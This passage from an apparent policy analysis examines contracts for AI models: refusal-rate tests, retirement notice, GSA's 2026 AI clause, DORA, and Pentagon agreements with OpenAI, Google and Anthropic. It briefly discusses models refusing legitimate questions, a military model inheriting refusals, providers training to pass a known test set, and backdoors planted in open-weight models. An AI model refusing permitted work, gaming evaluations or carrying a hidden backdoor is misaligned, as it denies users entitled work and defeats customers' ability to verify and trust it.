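| Subcontractor disclosure | The seller names every model and hosting company in its product and gives 30 days' notice of changes | Shared dependence | Fingerprints of any weights the customer receives |

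Availability promises are common but easy to misread. A 99.9% promise allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month, and it normally covers whether the service responds, not the quality of its responses. Claude kept responding during most of the faults of 2025 and 2026, so customers could have claimed little under an availability clause.

A hospital that wants protection against worse answers has to define "worse" in the contract. If its model refuses 2% of legitimate questions, the hospital and the provider could agree to test it on 1,140 such questions and treat 35 or more refusals as a breach. If the true rate stayed at 2%, chance alone would produce 35 or more refusals in about one test in 100. If the rate doubled to 4%, the test would catch the change more than 95% of the time. A third party should hold the questions, because a provider that had seen them could train the model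 to answer those specific questions.

### What providers publish

Providers' standard terms for retiring models vary. Anthropic has promised in its developer documentation to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. Amazon has promised at least six months for models on Bedrock, its cloud service for AI. OpenAI publishes shutdown dates model by model for developers, but ChatGPT subscribers lost GPT-4o on the day GPT-5 launched.

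Anthropic's 60-day minimum is about 43 working days, so the bank that needs 50 working days to replace its anti-money-laundering model would run more than a week over. Amazon's minimum would give it plenty of time. The bank could also try to negotiate a longer period.

Standard terms give customers less financial protection. Anthropic's and OpenAI's business terms have generally capped liability at what the customer paid over the previous 12 months, and they exclude most indirect losses. A large bank may be able to negotiate a higher cap, but a county health department usually accepts the standard terms without negotiating.

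### US federal purchasing rules

Budget director Vought's (2025) memorandum M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, sets the basic rules for civilian agencies. It covers contracts from solicitations issued since about the end of September 2025. Agencies must ensure that the components they need to run and monitor an AI system stay available for as long as necessary. Read literally, this comes close to requiring escrow, but agencies can decide how to comply. They must also bar vendors from training commercial models on nonpublic government data without consent. Mondaq's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies* adds that contracts should cover testing before the award and protection against dependence on one vendor.

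Vought's memorandum exempts national security systems and intelligence agencies, so it would not have governed Claude on the Pentagon's classified networks. It also exempts common commercial products with AI built in, such as a word processor that suggests text.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, has written a more detailed clause. Its March 2026 draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have given the government an irrevocable license to use a contractor's AI for any lawful purpose. It would also have barred the system from refusing work because of the contractor's or provider's "discretionary policies". GSA removed both provisions from its June draft after industry protests, as Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) explain in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*.

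GSA issued the final text at the end of September as a class deviation, which lets it change its purchasing rules before formal rulemaking. The clause took effect on October 19. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports these main terms:

- The contractor must tell the government within seven days of any material change that significantly worsens bias, safety limits, performance or truthfulness.
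- The government can test the model with its own automated assessments and suspend its use at any time.
- If the government terminates for cause, the contractor's liability for the cost of removing the system is at most 25% of the affected order.

Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) adds that the clause overrides conflicting commercial terms, including ones a user accepts by clicking. Contractors must report material violations of the clause within 72 hours.

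The seven-day notice is more than most private customers get, but it depends on the contractor detecting the change. In the June draft, the seven days began when the contractor identified the problem. Anthropic needed more than a week to find the bug that made Claude Code forget its earlier reasoning. Under a clause like that, Anthropic could have given notice after fixing the bug.

The drafts also required contractors to make a reasonable effort to let agencies try a new model alongside the old one, for 30 days with a major version and 15 with a minor one. PilieroMazza, a law firm, describes the same periods in the June draft. Thirty days would be long enough for the bank to test its new model but not to get it approved.

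Many sellers do not control the models in their products. Baker Botts' *GSA’s New AI Clause* gives the example of a 200-person company that sells a document tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. Under the March draft, the company would have had to vouch for its model provider's compliance with every provision, even though it had bought access to the model under a click-through agreement it could not negotiate. Contractors also objected to guaranteeing what only the model provider controls, according to the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026).

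GSA partly accepted this complaint. Contractors must now use "best efforts" to vet AI subcontractors, and they pass the clause on only to those that handle government data. An Nvidia executive quoted by Will had argued that obligations should depend on who handles the data rather than on "the model's authorship". That makes sense for privacy but not for backdoors, because a company can plant one in an open-weight model without ever seeing a customer's data. GSA kept its foreign-control requirements for open-weight models but exempted models whose developers also publish the code and data.

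The clause could also expose providers to political pressure. It requires "reasonable efforts" toward accuracy and objectivity, and it lets the government test for "unsolicited ideological content". *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026) quotes Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, who doesn't know what that phrase means. A provider that is also unsure may change its model as a precaution, which would cause drift for its other customers.

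### Banks in the European Union and Britain

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 17, 2025. It covers digital services in general, which will normally include online foundation models. Every contract has to state where the provider processes data, what service levels it promises and how the customer gets its data back if the provider fails.

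DORA requires much more when the service supports a critical or important function. The provider must report developments that could materially affect its service, and must give the bank and its supervisors rights of access, inspection and audit. The contract must also include a transition period in which the provider keeps supplying the service while the bank moves elsewhere. For the bank in the earlier example, this period should be at least ten weeks. Separately, the bank must have a tested exit plan.

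These are the strongest general rules on the subject, but they were written for conventional technology. A bank that gets its data back after a provider's bankruptcy still doesn't have the model that processed it. An audit can show who changed a system prompt and when, but not whether the weights contain a backdoor. The bank must also send its supervisor a first report within 24 hours of becoming aware of a major incident, so it should demand reports from its provider sooner than GSA's 72 hours.

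European supervisors can also oversee the most important suppliers directly. Their first list, published in November 2025, named 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. If a bank buys Claude through Amazon, its direct supplier is therefore supervised, but Anthropic is only a subcontractor.

Britain has a similar regime for critical third parties, with rules in force since January 1, 2025. The rules apply only to companies the Treasury designates, which must map and test their important services, report incidents to regulators and prepare for the end of a service. By January 2026 the Treasury had designated no companies, and a parliamentary committee urged it that month to designate major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year. Banks remain responsible for their own contracts under older outsourcing rules.

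Under DORA, regulators can fine an uncooperative supplier and, as a last resort, tell banks to stop using it. British regulators can likewise restrict a designated supplier's services. Threatening to halt or restrict a service may improve the supplier's behavior, but doing it would cause the kind of exit that the rules are supposed to help banks survive.

### The Pentagon's other providers

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon for classified work on the evening of February 27, hours after the government broke with Anthropic, and published excerpts the next day. The agreement lets the Pentagon use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes. The excerpts prohibit using the models to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. After criticism, OpenAI and the Pentagon added a term prohibiting intentional domestic surveillance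 of Americans.

The restriction on weapons adds little to existing rules, which the department partly writes itself. OpenAI argued that the agreement refers to the rules as they stood at signing, so a later change in policy would not loosen it. The company also keeps some control by running the models only in the cloud, retaining discretion over its safety systems and involving employees with security clearances. OpenAI said it could end the contract if the department broke the terms. An army planning for continuity would have to count this as a way it could lose its provider.

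Google's terms appear to give the government more. The Information, a technology news site, reported in April that Google had agreed to let the government use its AI for any lawful purpose in classified work and would help adjust its filters on request. The agreement reportedly says the AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but it gives Google no veto over lawful operations. xAI also accepted all lawful uses. Neither company has published its full contract, so outsiders can't compare their provisions on updates, retirement or exit.

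### Does "any lawful use" remove the provider's control?

The Pentagon reasons that a provider controls its customer through the power to forbid uses, so a provider that gives up this power no longer controls the customer. If Anthropic had signed the clause, the department would not have had to wonder whether a question about an operation in January was the start of an objection. Officers could also have used the model for new lawful tasks without asking anyone to interpret a policy.

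But the model may still refuse requests that the clause permits. GSA's March draft prohibited refusals based on company policy but explicitly did not require anyone to retrain the model or alter its weights. Gibson Dunn's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026) interprets the prohibition as covering filters and other limits that operate while the model runs. A contractor could therefore have complied by switching off its filters, and the model might still have refused a soldier's request because of its training.

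EdgeRunner's military model inherited its refusals from an OpenAI model, even though that model's license allowed soldiers to ask all the questions it refused. To remove such refusals, a customer needs either the provider's promise to retrain the model or the model's weights and the right to retrain them.

A provider can also wait for the contract to end. After more than 3,000 Google employees protested against Project Maven, which used AI to identify objects in drone footage, the company kept working on it but did not seek the follow-on contracts. Trope explains that federal contractors often have to wait because standard federal terms require them to keep working during a dispute, whereas commercial contracts seldom do. The Pentagon's 2025 agreements with AI companies fell outside the usual purchasing regulations, so the duty to keep working would apply only if the parties had written it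 in.

A contractor that has to complete its current contract can still decline to offer its next model on the same terms. A two-year "any lawful use" agreement therefore protects the Pentagon for two years at most if the contractor changes its mind. A longer contract or an option to renew would protect it more than broader permission would.

### When a promise fails

A customer that proves a breach of contract usually gets money, often long after the disruption, and the money can't undo it. After CrowdStrike's faulty update in July 2024, Delta Air Lines canceled about 7,000 flights and estimated its losses at around $500 million. CrowdStrike replied that its contract with Delta capped its liability in the single-digit millions. In May 2025, a Georgia judge let most of Delta's lawsuit proceed.

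Caps on what customers can recover leave a similar gap in contracts for models. A hospital that pays $240,000 a year and loses $3 million in a week's disruption could recover at most 8% of its loss if the cap is 12 months of fees. Under GSA's 25% cap, an agency that spends $600,000 removing a system it bought under a $1 million order can recover $250,000. Higher caps would give providers more reason to be careful, but they would also raise prices, and some providers would refuse to serve hospitals.

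A government order can make it illegal for a provider to fulfill a contract. Most contracts excuse a provider that stops to obey the law, and Woodward and Rogoyski note that allied users had no contractual remedy when they lost Fable in June. An order may also apply to the customer, and no clause in a contract with Anthropic could have prevented the government from dropping the company or later returning to it. GSA removed Anthropic from its main purchasing schedule on the evening of President Trump's February order, according to Venable's *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns*. Technology trade groups told the D.C. Circuit in TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026) that customers had terminated contracts and that some companies needed to rebuild products containing Claude. By October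 27 the government was buying again, with a 40% discount for federal agencies, according to Wilkinson's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (2026).

An insolvent provider may be unable to pay its engineers or its cloud bill, let alone damages. A customer with an unpaid claim then joins the other creditors. Exit assistance is also least useful in this case, because the staff who were supposed to provide it have left.

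A ministry can make its provider promise that a model contains no backdoor, but it would probably never be able to prove a breach. The promise still has some value because it gives an honest provider a reason to vet its staff and secure its training data, but it does nothing to stop a dishonest provider from inserting a backdoor.

### Remedies that don't need a court

A clause protects customers better when they can enforce it themselves. For example, a limit on refusals works if a hospital runs the agreed test every month and can return to the previous version immediately when the model fails. Pullin and colleagues advise contractors to record cases in which a commercial model declines government work. Customers should also record refusals, because a log made at the time is better evidence than a doctor's memory.

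The rights to notice of changes, version pinning and rollback all depend on such tests. Without the tests, the hospital has to take the provider's word that nothing changed. Rollback also requires somebody to keep the old version running. If only the provider has the weights, the hospital can't roll back once the provider shuts down.

Contractual retirement dates and transition periods protect a customer that has no copy of the model, as long as the provider is solvent, willing and legally free to continue the service. If any of these conditions fails, the customer needs a running copy or one held in escrow, with a license already in force. A bank could also pay in arrears rather than a year in advance, so that it can withhold payment during a dispute instead of suing for a refund.

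Most small institutions can't negotiate any of this alone. GSA could override click-through terms because it buys for so many agencies, and a group of hospitals could do the same on a smaller scale by buying together. A hospital with no bargaining power can still choose the supplier that gives more notice before retiring a model, keep its own test set, and avoid giving the model work that its staff couldn't take back within the notice period.
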